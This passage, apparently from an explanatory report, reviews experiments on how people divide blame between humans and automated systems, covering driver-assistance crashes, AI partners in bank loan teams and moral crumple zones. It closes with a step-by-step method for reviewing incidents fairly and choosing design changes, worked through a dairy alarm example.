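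Participants recognized that distraction makes a driver less able to avoid a crash. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower on awareness, out of 100, and less able to take over, but did not hold them less responsible. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below. Distracted drivers got about 10 points more blame than attentive ones, and whether they had chosen the distraction made no significant difference.

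According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, blaming these drivers may be unreasonable, because long supervision itself makes people inattentive. The argument is strongest for drivers who were watching the road or whose minds had wandered. A driver who decides to read the news deliberately gives up some of their ability to supervise, and can fairly be blamed for that choice. Many of the study's participants gave similar reasons for holding drivers responsible, such as that drivers know from the manual that they have to supervise. Participants were asked only how "responsible" each party was, which mixed duty, causation and blame. Most had little or no experience of driving such cars, and the stories they read did not explain how supervision affects attention.

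*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people hold a human more responsible when the partner is an AI instead of a colleague. Across four online experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team whose loan processing had gone wrong, without learning which member had caused the error. They then divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all the human's).

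| Whose part participants judged, and the error | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| An employee's, falsified financial information | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 |
| An employee's, wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Their own, loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| An employee's, discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Their own, discriminatory lending (repeat) | 55.6 | 45.3 |

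People assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI. This held in every comparison, whether the harm was serious or minor. People also assigned more responsibility to an employee than to themselves.

In the experiment on falsified information and file numbers, participants rated the human as more autonomous than the AI, and this difference statistically explained a little under half of the effect. Participants rated autonomy after responsibility, so their responsibility ratings may have influenced their autonomy ratings. In another experiment, perceptions of the AI's mental abilities did not explain the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, and every story was about a bank.

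The paper describes an even split of responsibility as the rational answer, since the story contained no evidence against either member. That is debatable, because a person can object to a loan and an AI's role may be only to advise. In the first experiment, participants who imagined working with an AI still assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility. So an AI partner increases the human's share, but not always to more than half.

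### Where the findings conflict

Participants in the crash and loan studies put a lot of responsibility on the human without evidence of what the human could have done. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, found that 3,315 US residents who judged harm in medicine or war also held humans more responsible than machines. On a four-point scale, responsibility averaged 2.34 for human agents and 1.48 for AI programs and robots. People also held the supervisor of a supervised machine more responsible than the supervisor of an autonomous one, so supervision alone may attract blame.

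Other experiments found less of a preference. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people and found that blame depended on which party had broken a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, 300 people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. As AI involvement increased, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 4.4 to 3.9 out of 7, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. Earlier work is just as mixed. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people judged an autonomous car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly.

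These results may differ because the stories specified different facts. When participants learned who had broken a norm, or how much authority the human had, their judgements followed those facts. In the loan stories the cause was unknown, and participants put more of the blame on the human partner of an AI. The crash stories fit this explanation less well, because participants knew the driver was less able to respond and blamed the driver anyway. They may have seen distraction as a broken duty. No single experiment appears to have tested whether the specified facts explain the different results by adding and removing the same facts.

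The findings conflict more clearly on whether people judge themselves differently from others. People in the loan experiments assigned another employee about 9 points more responsibility than they assigned themselves, whereas Douer and Meyer's actors and observers did not differ overall. The loan participants imagined an organisational failure and assigned responsibility for it, while Douer and Meyer's students worked through 100 real decisions and rated how much the person had contributed. An organisation reviewing an accident is usually closer to the loan participants' position.

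### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A user who takes the blame for an automated system similarly protects its reputation and the people who designed or bought it.

An organisation can unintentionally leave a user to take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Designers keep a person in the system to handle unexpected events because they can't automate the response, but those are often the events in which the person has the least time and information. When the response fails, the log shows who the operator was and which button they pressed, but seldom the decision to have one operator cover all the alarms.

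The dairy operator in the first incident comes close to this position. He had to press the button, he had no information that could justify refusing, and others had decided what the screen would show. The employee in the fraud example fits less well, because they had good independent evidence and the authority to use it. If they had approved the transfer without opening the account, blame would have been fair. The term is useful for drawing attention to people with little control, but a reviewer who applies it to every user will overlook real negligence.

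Executives are seldom in a crumple zone, because they can change the system. In a case like UBS's, a calculation for the employee who received one warning could show whether that person responded sensibly, but not whether the people in charge had provided a warning system that staff could act on.

### A fair review

A review should establish what the user could have known and done before anyone rates responsibility. It should also examine every party before assigning blame to any of them, because Meier and colleagues found that more blame for one party meant less for the other. The following order does both:

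1. What did the user know at the time? Save the aid's output, the screen and any notes. Have at least one reviewer judge the case without knowing how it ended, mixed in with similar cases that ended well.
2. What was the user's duty, and did they have the information, time, skill and authority for it? If something was missing, find out who was supposed to provide it.
3. How strong did the user's evidence have to be to justify a different action, and how strong was it?
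4. If the user chose the worse action, how large was the expected loss, and what led to the choice? Fatigue, a misleading display and carelessness call for different responses.
5. Would the better action have prevented the harm?
6. Who chose the aid, its threshold, the staffing and the display, and what did they know about its errors?
7. Who should answer for what, and is a penalty justified?

In the dairy's first incident, the operator knew only that the alarm had sounded. He had authority to check the tank but no access to the filling time. He needed evidence of about 300 to 1 and had none, so flushing was right given what he knew, even though a check would have saved the milk. Managers ran the plant with about one short circuit a month and did not show filling times with the alarm. They should answer for that, and the operator should face no penalty.

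Each kind of finding leads to a different change in the design:

| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| Someone else had information the user needed | Show it with the alarm |
| The user had the information but misjudged the aid | Show how often its outputs are right, and practise on similar cases |
| The user lacked time or authority | Change the default, the staffing or the rule, or remove the duty |
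| The aid erred more often than promised | Repair it, retune it or withdraw it |
| Everyone acted well and the error rate was as expected | Accept the rate openly, or pay for a better aid |

Nyilasy and colleagues recommend logging the aid's recommendations, stating clearly who can override them, and giving employees a safe way to report near misses. Near misses are especially useful because any losses are too small to make people look for someone to blame.

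Before adopting a change, the organisation should test it on all past cases, not just the one that went wrong. After the milk was ruined, a manager might order operators to check every tank before flushing. At 15 minutes each, the 144 daily checks would take 36 hours, and the delays would cost about 2.9 million shekels a month to prevent one average loss of 5,040 shekels. The organisation could replay a few months of alarms with the filling times added to see how many checks the narrower rule requires and which false alarms it would have caught.
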